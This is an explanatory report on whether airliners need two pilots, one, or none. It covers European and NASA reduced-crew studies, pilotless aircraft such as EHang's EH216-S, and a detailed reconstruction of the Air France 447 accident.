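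A second pilot can also take over if the first collapses. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million. They don't give a unit of time, but the figure fits the long-standing rule of thumb in aviation medicine that a risk of incapacitation of about 1 per cent a year is acceptable. That is roughly one in a million per hour, spread over the 8,760 hours in a year.

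A pilot will collapse about once in a million hours. If two pilots collapse independently, both will do so in the same hour about once in a trillion hours, far less often than the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures. Independence isn't guaranteed, since both pilots may breathe the same fumes. With a lone pilot, collapses would exceed the limit a thousandfold if each one caused a crash. Any one-pilot arrangement therefore needs a backup that fails no more than once in every thousand times it is needed. The backup might be a colleague asleep nearby or a system that can land the aircraft.

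Security is a further concern. In March 2015, a Germanwings first officer locked the captain out behind the armoured cockpit door and flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Leaving one pilot alone for hours would make it routine for the other to be outside that door, and intruders or a violent passenger could also keep the resting pilot from getting back in.

### Why a person should answer for the flight

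ECA and IFALPA argue separately that as long as pilots remain accountable for a decision, they need a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. If a pilot and an AI system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable for the result, and they expect this to distort the pilot's judgement. For example, a captain who prefers Stuttgart might accept the software's choice of Cologne because they expect not to be blamed for following it.

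Pilots also base their case on their independence from the airline. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* describes the pilot as the "safety conscience" of air transport and an independent decision-maker. A captain can refuse to depart with a doubtful engine, whatever the delay costs. An airline could buy software that blocks such departures, but the airline or its supplier would set the threshold.

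A single captain with full authority would satisfy these arguments for keeping a person in command, and the law already makes one of the two pilots responsible for the flight. The demand for a second pilot depends entirely on the safety argument. Evidence could in principle overturn that argument, but better safety figures for the machine wouldn't settle who should be held responsible for an accident.

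### Where jobs come in

The associations represent pilots whose jobs are at stake. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that pilots' unions concerned about "safety and job security" welcomed EASA's 2025 decision to pause its work on reduced crews. The joint paper on AI also calls for collective compensation when companies build products from data that pilots generate in flight. ALPA cites polls showing public disapproval of smaller crews, but it conducted at least one of those polls itself.

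This interest is a good reason to check the associations' claims against other people's evidence, though it doesn't make them false. Pilots also have an unusually direct interest in preventing crashes, because they are on board. Airlines want lower costs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, so they aren't neutral either.

### Plans to fly with fewer pilots

Reduced-crew operations are the most direct test of the safety argument. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot flies from departure to arrival. Aircraft manufacturers have approached EASA about both, but European rules currently require two pilots on any jet airliner and on any commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats.

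On very long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay at the controls while the others sleep. With eMCO, two pilots could take turns flying alone while the other rests, and the airline could save the cost of the extra pilots. The European Cockpit Association says the aim is to stretch the legal limits on flight time, and that the industry intends SiPO to be the next step.

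The economics partly support that suspicion. Zon and Roelen assumed that the limits on flight time would stay the same, so they expected no economic benefit from eMCO, only the cost of new systems, procedures and training. Manufacturers would then have little reason to pursue it. The definition of eMCO that Zon and Roelen used also describes operations in which in-flight rest extends the flight time.

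### What the European study found

EASA commissioned a study of whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the work, which included interviews with manufacturers, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. In the version studied, one pilot could be alone for up to 150 minutes, including the time the other needed to wake up, recover and take a briefing. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) is a more preliminary attempt to identify the risks of full single-pilot flight.

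#### Fatigue and sleep inertia

Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. European guidance already allows for it. A pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, but must then wait 20 minutes before taking control. This "controlled rest" resembles a short version of eMCO.

In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested what happens when an emergency cuts a longer rest short. Five crews flew an A320 simulator from six in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. Two crews completed the planned rest and had an engine fire 40 minutes later. The other three had their rest cut short after 67 minutes because their destination closed, and the engine caught fire three minutes later.

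The crews with a newly woken pilot were about as fast as the others. On average, they pushed the engine's fire button after 1.0 minutes, compared with 0.9 for the other crews, and released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0. In one crew, however, the woken pilot judged himself unfit to act, and his colleague had to handle the fire alone. Fischer and colleagues also note that sleep inertia usually affects accuracy more than speed.

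The pilot flying alone may be the greater concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. But they couldn't use coffee or snacks to stay alert, as they normally would, and no crew flew the route with both pilots on duty throughout for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone. Only five crews volunteered in ten months, half the number Fischer and colleagues had wanted, which the researchers attribute partly to the subject being politically sensitive among pilots.

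#### Emergencies with one pilot at the controls

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger became seriously ill. In the other, one hydraulic system overheated and then a second lost its fluid. The captain returned within a few minutes of being called but was supposed to stay out of decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for sleep inertia.

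Most pilots coped easily with the sick passenger, and the median rating for mental demand while alone was 3 out of 10. The hydraulic failures were harder. Three pilots rated the mental demand at 8.1, 10 and 10, although another rated it near zero. All nine switched off the correct pumps, but one accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first warning and noticed only because this triggered another warning.

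The best evidence for cross-checking comes from how crews chose a diversion airport. In eight of the eighteen runs, the pilot flying diverted without waiting for the captain to take part, and in four of those the crew later changed the decision. One pilot had chosen Lisbon without noticing that it was closed, and realised this only while explaining the choice to the captain. Another crew's captain also picked Lisbon at first, after missing a notice about it. A second pilot can be useful without being better than the first, because explaining a decision to someone can be enough to expose a mistake.

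Other errors are harder to blame on flying alone. After the hydraulic failures, three crews calculated their landing distance without counting on reverse thrust, which still worked. Both pilots were back in their seats when they chose London, about an hour further away, despite an instruction to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch couldn't establish whether the crews had left out reverse thrust on purpose. The study also had no ordinary two-pilot crews for comparison, and they present their results as a way to find hazards rather than measure them.

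The 15-minute wait failed as a procedure because captains joined in early in five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic ones. This did no harm, since these captains had spent their rest period awake in a briefing room or at a coffee bar. A captain who had been asleep might also join in early while still impaired, which would invalidate a safety case that depends on the wait.

#### Noticing that a pilot is ill

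In eMCO, someone or something has to notice that the lone pilot is ill and wake the other pilot. Zon and Roelen cite a 1971 simulator experiment in which colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect a subtle incapacitation, averaging about 90 seconds. They found no instrument that could match a colleague across all forms of incapacitation. Eye trackers may not work well with sunglasses or in changing light, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes. Software could check for illogical inputs, but a pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch anything for a long time. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but detection would be much slower than with a second pilot in the cockpit, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

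Waking the resting pilot might also take too long. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds to act usefully. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time.

Toilet breaks are also a problem when one pilot flies while the other rests. The pilot flying has to stay strapped in for a rest period of up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go on average a little over two hours between toilet visits. If the pilot flying can't wait, nobody is at the controls, and the resting pilot may still be half asleep.

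#### What EASA concluded

Zon and Roelen concluded in June 2025 that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They gave most weight to incapacitation, sleep inertia and the loss of cross-checking. They didn't prove that eMCO would be more dangerous, because they didn't estimate an accident rate and manufacturers hadn't given them details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot. But the applicant has to show that a new way of flying is safe, so a lack of evidence is enough to stop it.

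EASA accepted the result for current cockpit designs. It has moved its rulemaking towards what it calls the "Smart Cockpit", with systems that reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and guard against security threats. EASA will consider smaller crews only after these systems have proved their value in normal two-pilot flights. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reported that IFALPA called the study "a clear validation" of pilots' concerns but "not a final verdict".

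Some opponents want a higher standard than EASA, which asks only for equivalent safety. An information paper for the assembly of ICAO (2025), the UN's aviation body, objected that nobody had proved automated replacements "safer than" two well-trained and well-rested pilots. But real crews aren't always well rested, and a fair comparison would include tired ones. In the European study's survey, many pilots said they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so.

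### The American comparison of one pilot with two

NASA and the FAA ran the comparison the European experiments lacked. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 36 airline pilots in 18 crews flew normal and abnormal scenarios in the FAA's Boeing 737-800 simulator. Some flew as an ordinary crew of two. In the reduced-crew condition, one pilot rested behind a device that blocked the sights and sounds of the flight until the other asked for help. In the single-pilot condition, a captain or first officer flew alone from the left seat.

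The researchers introduced six kinds of failure, including a hydraulic leak, a failed drive shaft and the loss of two generators. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues examined the generator failure separately in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*. Bailey, Kramer and colleagues (2017) reported the overall results in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*. Single pilots had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews and rated safety and performance significantly worse, but the pilots overcame the failures in every crew arrangement.

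Both sides can use this result. A lone pilot can evidently handle a serious failure in a cockpit built for two, which some opponents might not have expected. But a few dozen successful runs are too few to reveal an outcome that occurs once in a thousand such failures, and certification depends on outcomes much rarer than that. The higher workload is more informative because it suggests that a lone pilot has less capacity left if something else goes wrong.

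### The industry's reply

Manufacturers and airlines say they can reduce crews without reducing safety. *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, by Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, presents a concept for reduced-crew flight led by the avionics company Rockwell Collins. It claims that the change, "properly implemented", could save money while maintaining safety. The design would support the pilot with advanced automation, staff on the ground or both. The industry also expects to run short of pilots. The original motive for reducing crews was financial, but a possible shortage is now a major factor, according to *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute.

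ATI traces the decline in flight crew from four on the de Havilland Comet in 1952 to three on the Boeing 747-300 in 1983 and two on the Airbus A350 in 2015. Technology took over the work of the radio operator and then the flight engineer, and flying continued to get safer. Each cut still left two people who could fly the aircraft and check each other, but going from two to one would remove that backup as well as some of the labour.

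A stronger reply is that researchers have mostly tested single-pilot flying in cockpits designed for two. The NASA trial used a present-day flight deck, and the European teams used the current A320 and A350. A cockpit designed for one pilot might shut down a burning engine itself, check the pilot's entries and keep the aircraft stable if the pilot collapsed. Design makes a difference. Pilots in the Munich experiment said the hydraulic failures would have been much harder to handle in an A320 or A330. Several of them also asked for software that would suggest diversion airports as a second opinion, which the associations' own terms for AI would allow.

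*Single-pilot airline operations* reports that most major aircraft manufacturers and avionics suppliers are working on single-pilot aircraft. Airbus was expected to continue its research after EASA's pause, according to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*. Dubois reported progress at Airbus in *New Research and Technologies Fuel Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, but also that the case for keeping two people on the flight deck was gaining support among safety experts.

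EASA's plan to prove the new systems with two pilots aboard would work better for some systems than for others. Drowsiness is common, so evidence on drowsiness monitors should build up quickly, but sudden collapse is rare. At a rate of one collapse per million hours for each pilot, a fleet of 1,000 airliners flying 4,000 hours a year each would see about eight cases annually. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one collapse in a thousand, an engineer would need about 3,000 cases without a miss, which would take that fleet about 375 years. Manufacturers would have to rely largely on simulated collapses. Flights with two alert pilots also cannot show how someone behaves after two hours alone, so at some point a regulator would have to allow trials with one pilot at the controls, probably on cargo flights or with a second pilot awake nearby.

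## The case for aircraft that decide without a pilot

Supporters of full automation, some of whom are building aircraft with no cockpit, see the crew as a leading cause of accidents, while pilots' associations see it as the last defence against them. The supporters object to EASA's gradual approach as well as to the pilots' demands. They think the worst arrangement is a machine that does nearly everything while a mostly idle person monitors it, and that aviation should move through that stage as quickly as possible.

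### Why supporters would remove the pilot

The argument starts from accident statistics. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA team (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) notes that analysts implicate human error in up to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2017) report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* that flight crew error is implicated in over 60 per cent of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation attributes most accidents to inadvertent crew errors caused by normal limits of the human body and mind. If so, better training can make these errors rarer but can't eliminate them.

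Flight computers don't tire as pilots do, so they work as well in the eleventh hour of a flight as in the first. When engineers find a fault after an incident, they can also correct it in every aircraft of the type, while an airline has to teach the same lesson to thousands of pilots, some of whom will remember it better than others.

Supporters of full automation don't think a supervising pilot solves the problem. If the automation handles 9,999 flights in 10,000, the pilot gets almost no practice at taking over, the one task that justifies having a supervisor. Better automation makes that task harder, because it handles the easy failures and leaves the pilot only the unusual ones.

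One argument for removing the pilot is that engineers would have to solve problems they can now leave to a person at a critical moment, though they might not succeed. On today's airliners, the autopilot may disconnect when the airspeed readings disagree, and engineers can accept this because two pilots are there to take over. Without pilots, engineers would have to give the aircraft another way to estimate its speed, or a combination of pitch and power that is safe to hold without knowing the speed, and then show that it works.

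Removing the pilot could also make air taxis more profitable, because in a five-seat aircraft the pilot draws a salary and takes a seat that could go to a paying passenger. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes autonomous passenger transport as the "holy grail" for making such flights common and affordable.

### EHang's EH216-S

The pilotless passenger aircraft nearest to regular service is the EH216-S, a two-seat electric model with 16 rotors, made by the Chinese company EHang. China's civil aviation authority, the CAAC, approved the design by granting it a type certificate on 12 October 2023.

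No existing rules fitted such an aircraft, so the CAAC wrote new ones, which appear in English in ICAO's *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022). The aircraft must fly its planned route autonomously, and its flight control functions must not depend on the data link to the ground. A remote crew can fly it manually, but the system must keep their commands within the flight envelope. A propulsion failure must not require the crew to act immediately to keep the remaining motors working. If the aircraft leaves its route to avoid an obstacle, it must notify the crew but does not need their approval.

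The remote crew is therefore on the loop, meaning they can intervene, but the aircraft can handle an emergency before they do. EHang told Aviation Today (2022) that a fail-safe system assesses the aircraft's condition after a malfunction and determines whether it should continue or land nearby. The CAAC's conditions have no section on machine learning, and none of these functions obviously needs it. Conventional control software can follow a stored route, balance the aircraft by changing rotor speeds and switch to a backup. The EH216-S probably uses fixed rules for most or all of its flying.

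The original certificate allowed the aircraft to fly only in easy conditions. The *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2023) required it to stay within 120 metres of the ground and within sight of the remote crew, in daylight, in segregated airspace and over sparsely populated areas. It could not fly over water or in rain, snow or thick fog. The system also needed at least two remote operators, so a full flight had at least one operator per passenger, a higher staffing ratio than a small helicopter's. The economic case depends on letting each operator supervise several aircraft, which the CAAC anticipates in its conditions.

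On 28 March 2025, the CAAC issued operating certificates to two companies, in Guangzhou and Hefei. EHang said the certificates allow paid flights, but only sightseeing trips that return to their starting point. These flights count as "human-carrying" rather than passenger transport, which would mean regular services on published routes. EHang also said people in both cities would be able to buy tickets.

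More than a year later, in July 2026, the Hefei centre was in trial operation but still had no approval to sell tickets to the public, according to 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, a report in a Chinese business newspaper. Approval was then delayed further because a piloted light aircraft had crashed in late June. EHang was not involved, but regulators became more cautious about all low-altitude flying, according to Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026). EHang withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* calls the company's situation in China an "indefinite regulatory stall".

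EHang has nevertheless flown a good deal. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) reports nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries. That total doesn't show how many flights carried people, but a company executive quoted by 闫 (2026) in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* counted over 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei.

### Wisk, Reliable Robotics and Merlin

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary in California, is building a four-passenger electric air taxi that will never have a pilot on board. Most of its American rivals plan to start with piloted aircraft. Wisk's Generation 6 model first flew in December 2025, and the company needs FAA certification before it can carry paying passengers.

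Wisk's "multi-vehicle supervisors" would each oversee up to three aircraft from the ground and could step in if necessary. Wisk says its decision-making software follows set procedures and is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. This is rule-based automation with an unusual amount of authority. It would have no AI level under EASA's scheme, even though its human supervisor would have about as much authority as a supervisor at Level 3A.

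Reliable Robotics, also in California, is automating an existing aircraft, the single-engine Cessna Caravan, which cargo airlines use to carry parcels to small airports. Its system taxis, takes off, flies the route and lands, while a remote pilot directs the flight and talks to air traffic control. In November 2023, a Caravan flew for about 12 minutes with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised from a control centre about 50 miles away. The FAA had accepted the company's certification plan earlier that year. Reliable Robotics has kept machine learning out of the flight controls and aims to certify the system under existing rules. It intends to introduce the system with a pilot on board before moving the pilot to the ground.

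Merlin, based in Boston, puts the decision-making on the aircraft so that the flight doesn't depend on someone at a ground station. It has tested its system on a Caravan in New Zealand, with safety pilots on board, and has a US military contract to adapt the system to the C-130J transport. Merlin plans to reduce the crew before removing it, so its first products would be closer to the single-pilot cockpit than to Wisk's air taxi. It uses learned models to understand controllers' spoken instructions, a task nobody has managed to write adequate rules for.

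The developers mostly avoid machine learning where an error could destroy the aircraft, so full automation doesn't have to wait for regulators to approve learned models.

### Airbus's automatic flights

Airbus has run the best-known tests on a full-size airliner. In December 2019, an A350-1000 took off automatically at Toulouse using cameras and image-recognition software, without the radio beam that ordinary automatic landing systems need. Airbus completed the project, called Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL), in 2020 after more than 500 flights. It used about 450 of them to collect video for developing the algorithms and only six to test the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings on each.

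ATTOL showed that an airliner can guide itself by camera in conditions the test team chose. Pilots were on board throughout, so it didn't test whether the aircraft could cope with nobody there to step in. A later project, DragonFly, came closer to testing that. In 2023, Airbus announced that it was testing an A350 that could select a diversion airport and land there if the crew became incapacitated, taking account of weather and restricted airspace on the way.

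When ATTOL ended, Airbus said that pilots would "remain at the heart of operations" and that automation would free them to concentrate on strategic decisions. That is compatible with its interest in smaller crews, since a system like DragonFly could also back up a lone pilot.

### What the accident figures leave out

The 80 per cent figure is weaker support for full automation than it seems. "Human error" can include mistakes by mechanics and controllers, who would still be there without pilots. "Implicated" also means that error was one of a series of causes. In many accidents, a machine fails and then the crew responds badly. Removing the crew would remove the bad response, but something else would still have to deal with the failure.

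Designers make errors as well. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Automation replaces some pilot errors with design errors, which more people have time to find but which can affect every aircraft of the type.

The larger problem is that an accident count includes only the failures that nobody corrected. If a pump fails and the crew follows the checklist and lands normally, investigators don't open a file. Holbrook and colleagues object that safety decisions therefore rest on a small and unrepresentative sample. Measuring what pilots contribute would require counting the accidents they prevented, which aviation has never done systematically. Accident files also omit the times when envelope protection or a collision warning saved a crew from its own mistake.

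#### How often crews manage a malfunction

The most widely quoted estimate, which NASA researchers repeated in their article for ALPA, is that crews manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights. It comes from line operations safety audits, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a scheduled flight and notes what goes wrong and how the crew responds. A working group of FAA and industry specialists published the figure in 2013.

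Holbrook's slide presentation *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019) compares how often crews manage malfunctions with how often human error contributes to accidents. Jet airliners made about 244 million departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80 per cent of these accidents, it contributed to about 310. If crews managed a malfunction on 20 per cent of departures, they did so about 48.8 million times, or roughly 157,000 times for every accident involving human error.

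This doesn't mean that pilots prevented 48.8 million accidents. Audit observers can count a failed display or a nuisance warning as a malfunction, and many such faults would be harmless even if the crew ignored them. Observers also can't record what would have happened if the crew hadn't acted, and crews may be more careful with an observer behind them.

The figures help show how reliable automation would have to be to match the pilots. Even on the generous assumption that full automation would have prevented all 310 accidents and caused none of a new kind, it would still have had to handle the malfunctions. If every malfunction would have ended in an accident without the right response, automation could have failed on no more than one in 157,000 without causing more accidents than occurred with pilots. If only one malfunction in a thousand was that dangerous, there were about 48,800 dangerous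 ones, and automation could have failed on one in 157 of them. Engineers might reach the second target quite soon, but the first is extremely demanding. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because nobody has measured how many malfunctions would become accidents without a crew.

#### Measuring the pilots' contribution directly

NASA has also used a simulator to try to measure what pilots contribute. Its Boeing 737 trials compared two pilots with one, and included the airspeed failure that Etherington and colleagues studied. The comparison was controlled because every crew faced the same fault. But the trials can show only how much a second pilot adds, not how much the first does, because no run had an empty cockpit with automation designed for it.

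Holbrook and colleagues took a broader approach, interviewing pilots and controllers, reading voluntary safety reports and searching recorded flight data for signs that people had anticipated, monitored, responded to or learned from a problem. For example, a crew might slow down early because the aircraft ahead has reported turbulence. Studies like this are good at finding things pilots do that no manual mentions, which designers of autonomous aircraft ought to know about. They don't show how often pilots do these things, and people may exaggerate when they describe their own good decisions.

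The rebuttal is right that pilots' share of accidents doesn't show that flying without them would be safer. But the NASA work doesn't show that it would be more dangerous, and supporters can fairly answer that most malfunctions have a checklist, which a computer can follow.

### When the link fails

Critics worry that an aircraft supervised from the ground will lose contact with its supervisor. The EH216-S communicates over mobile-phone networks, which sometimes fail. The CAAC requires redundant links, using different providers if they are commercial mobile networks, and an aircraft that reconnects automatically and can fly independently in the meantime. Wisk and Merlin would similarly argue that if the aircraft makes its own decisions, losing the link is only an inconvenience.

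That reply is reasonable, but a developer can't claim both that a remote supervisor catches the system's errors and that losing the supervisor doesn't matter. If the aircraft is safe without the supervisor, then the supervisor adds little to its safety and shouldn't be counted as a safeguard. If the aircraft needs the supervisor in some emergencies, the link has to be reliable in those emergencies, including ones such as an electrical failure that might damage the link itself.

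An attacker could also use the link to gain control of the aircraft. The CAAC's conditions require protection against unauthorised control and malicious attack. The more power a remote supervisor has over the aircraft, the more an intruder would gain. Restricting manual commands to the flight envelope limits the damage but wouldn't prevent a collision, because an aircraft can hit a building while flying well within its envelope.

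### Emergencies nobody planned for

When pilots argue that aircraft still need them, their favourite examples are emergencies that had no checklist. In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the control surfaces no longer responded. The crew, helped by an off-duty instructor, steered to the airport at Sioux City by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, which no autopilot of the time could have done. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

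NASA later automated this technique, which gives supporters of automation an unusually good reply. In 1995, its researchers landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, under computer control using engine thrust alone. The computer could make small, frequent thrust corrections more steadily than a person. Engineers can turn one crew's improvisation into software that every aircraft carries, so that repeating it doesn't depend on an instructor happening to be on board.

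But the software came six years after the accident and because of it, so somebody had to improvise first. A fleet without pilots could respond to a new kind of emergency only in ways its designers had anticipated, and would probably lose the first aircraft if those were inadequate. Supporters can point to the ordinary accidents in which a tired crew mishandled a routine approach. Losing a few flights to strange emergencies could be worth it if automation prevented many more ordinary accidents, which is the same reasoning as the net safety benefit in EASA's draft. Whether it would be worth it depends on the rates at which automation would cause and prevent accidents, and neither side has those rates for airliners.

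### Who answers for a crash

The pilot associations ECA and IFALPA want a person who both controls the flight and is accountable for it. With no pilot, the obvious candidates for accountability are the airline, the manufacturer and the remote operator.

Supporters argue that families can be compensated without showing that a pilot was negligent. Under the Montreal Convention, which governs most international air travel, an airline is liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident whether or not it was at fault, up to 151,880 special drawing rights (an international unit worth somewhat more than a dollar). The airline can contest only the part of a claim above that limit, by showing that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. After the family is paid, the airline's insurer can pursue the manufacturer.

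Blame is harder to assign when an aircraft decides without a pilot. A remote supervisor monitoring three aircraft could face prosecution for missing an alert that no one could reasonably have caught, because they were the only person involved at the time. Regulators could prevent this by making the holder of the operating certificate answerable for the system's decisions and limiting the supervisor's duties to what one person can do. That would deal with the unfairness, but it wouldn't replace a captain who can refuse to depart with a doubtful engine unless the operator gave someone on the ground the same independence.

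### From a two-seater to an airliner

Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, told Aviation Week that it was easier to start autonomous passenger transport with air taxis because they are smaller and carry fewer people. EASA's AI roadmap at the time still listed single-pilot operation of large airliners as possible by 2030 and fully autonomous airliners by 2035. EASA's pause on reduced crews makes the 2030 date unlikely, and the 2035 date depended on it.

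Small aircraft are a sensible place to begin because an accident kills fewer people. But their record might not be good evidence about airliners, which fly in very different conditions.

| | EH216-S under its 2023 certificate | Long-haul airliner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People on board | Up to 2 | Often 300 or more |
| Height | Up to 120 metres above the ground | About 10,000 to 12,000 metres |
| Weather and light | Daylight, no rain, snow or thick fog | Day and night, in most weather |
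| Other traffic | Segregated airspace | Shared airspace, under controllers' instructions |
| After a serious failure | Land within minutes | May have to fly on for hours |

The last row matters most. An aircraft flying low on a short route with landing places nearby can respond to almost any fault by landing, so its software doesn't have to diagnose the fault very well. An airliner in mid-Atlantic with smoke in the cabin can't land right away. Its pilots or software must work out what is burning, which systems the aircraft can do without, and whether to head for a near airport in bad weather or a distant one in good weather. EHang's flights provide almost no evidence about such decisions.

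EHang's 100,000 flights are also few by airline standards. Even if none had a serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence. Airliners have a fatal accident once in several million flights.

Some of this experience carries over to airliners. EHang is learning how ground crews divide supervision and how often mobile links fail, which later designers can use for aircraft of any size. Reliable Robotics' Caravan has made few uncrewed flights, but it is a useful guide to airliners because it is a conventional aeroplane that uses ordinary airports and has to fit in with other traffic. A cargo airline could also fly it for years without putting passengers at risk. Evidence from larger cargo aircraft on long routes would be more relevant, but no operator yet flies one without a pilot.

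## Air France 447: what happened when the autopilot handed back control

EASA's scheme and the pilots' demand for two people in command both depend on pilots being able to take over when automation stops. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, disconnected at 35,000 feet above the Atlantic, at night and in cloud. Two first officers had to take over. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 216 passengers and 12 crew died.

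France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, knew little about what the pilots had done until searchers recovered the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres in May 2011. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

### From cruise to the sea

The captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, left for his rest break at 02:02 UTC. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was the captain's relief and the less experienced of the two remaining pilots, with 2,936 hours, 807 of them on that aircraft type. The pilot monitoring, in the left-hand seat, had 6,547 hours.

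An A330 measures airspeed with three Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. Computers calculate the speed from the difference between the pressure inside a probe and the pressure of the surrounding air. The probes have heaters, but in some storm clouds ice crystals enter faster than the heaters can melt them. The pressure in the blocked tube then drops, and so does the displayed speed, usually for a minute or two.

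The flight control computers guard against a faulty probe by comparing the three speeds and using the middle one. If one speed differs too much from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, they reject both. This works well when a single probe fails, but ice can block all three at almost the same time because they fly through the same cloud.

On flight 447, two of the three airspeed readings fell sharply within about two seconds. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 and the autothrust a few seconds later. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls also switched from "normal law", the set of rules that includes Airbus's stall protection, to "alternate law", which has a stall warning but no stall protection.

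A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. This can happen with the engines at full power and the nose pointing above the horizon. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, even if the aircraft is already falling.

The pilot flying said "I have the controls". A gust had rolled the aircraft to the right, and he corrected with large sideways movements of the stick while also pulling it back. Within about ten seconds the nose had risen from about 2.5 degrees in cruise to 11 degrees, and the aircraft was climbing fast. When investigators later simulated the same seconds with nobody touching the stick, the aircraft banked gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

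At 02:10:16, the pilot monitoring said they had lost the speeds. He then noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying pushed forward a little, but not enough to stop the climb. By 02:10:36, the left-hand speed display was correct again, at 223 knots, after 29 seconds of false readings. The aircraft was at about 37,000 feet and had not yet stalled.

The stall warning began sounding continuously at 02:10:51, when the aircraft was at about 37,500 feet. The pilot flying moved the thrust levers to maximum and pulled back on the sidestick again. Over the next minute, the adjustable tailplane moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed for the rest of the flight. About fifteen seconds after the warning began, all three displayed speeds agreed, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

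The captain returned to the cockpit at 02:11:42, less than a minute after the pilot monitoring started calling him. By then the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and descending at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The nose was still up and the engines were close to full power. The aircraft hit the water at 02:14:28, falling about as fast as it was moving forward.

### What the pilots could see and hear

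A central screen on the A330 lists failures and, for most of them, the actions the crew should take. It shows seven lines of messages, and the rest stay hidden until the crew clears others. On flight 447 it filled with messages about the consequences of the blocked probes, including the loss of the autopilot, the autothrust and normal law. No message identified the common cause or directed the pilots to the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilot monitoring had worked out that the airspeed readings were wrong, but he then read the messages aloud in no clear order, and neither pilot called for the procedure.

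The stall warning sounded twice in the first ten seconds, for less than a second each time. It should have lasted longer, but its threshold depends on the measured speed. Ice had blocked all three speed probes, which disabled the autopilot and probably led the computers to set the threshold as if the aircraft were flying slowly, when a wing can tolerate a steeper angle before stalling. Because the warnings were so short, they may have seemed like false alarms.

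The second problem came after the stall. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and switch off the stall warning. Engineers wrote this rule to prevent false alarms when the airflow is too weak to move the sensors. But the air met flight 447 at such a steep angle that the measured speeds became invalid while the plane was still falling. The warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the stall was worse than before. About half a minute later, the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was the correct response, but the measured speeds became valid again and the warning came back.

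The flight director added to the confusion. It consists of two bars on each pilot's main display, which show where to point the aircraft to follow a selected path. The bars disappear when the computers lack two valid speeds and return automatically when two speeds agree. On flight 447 the aircraft was climbing when the bars reappeared, so they came back in a mode that called for a climb.

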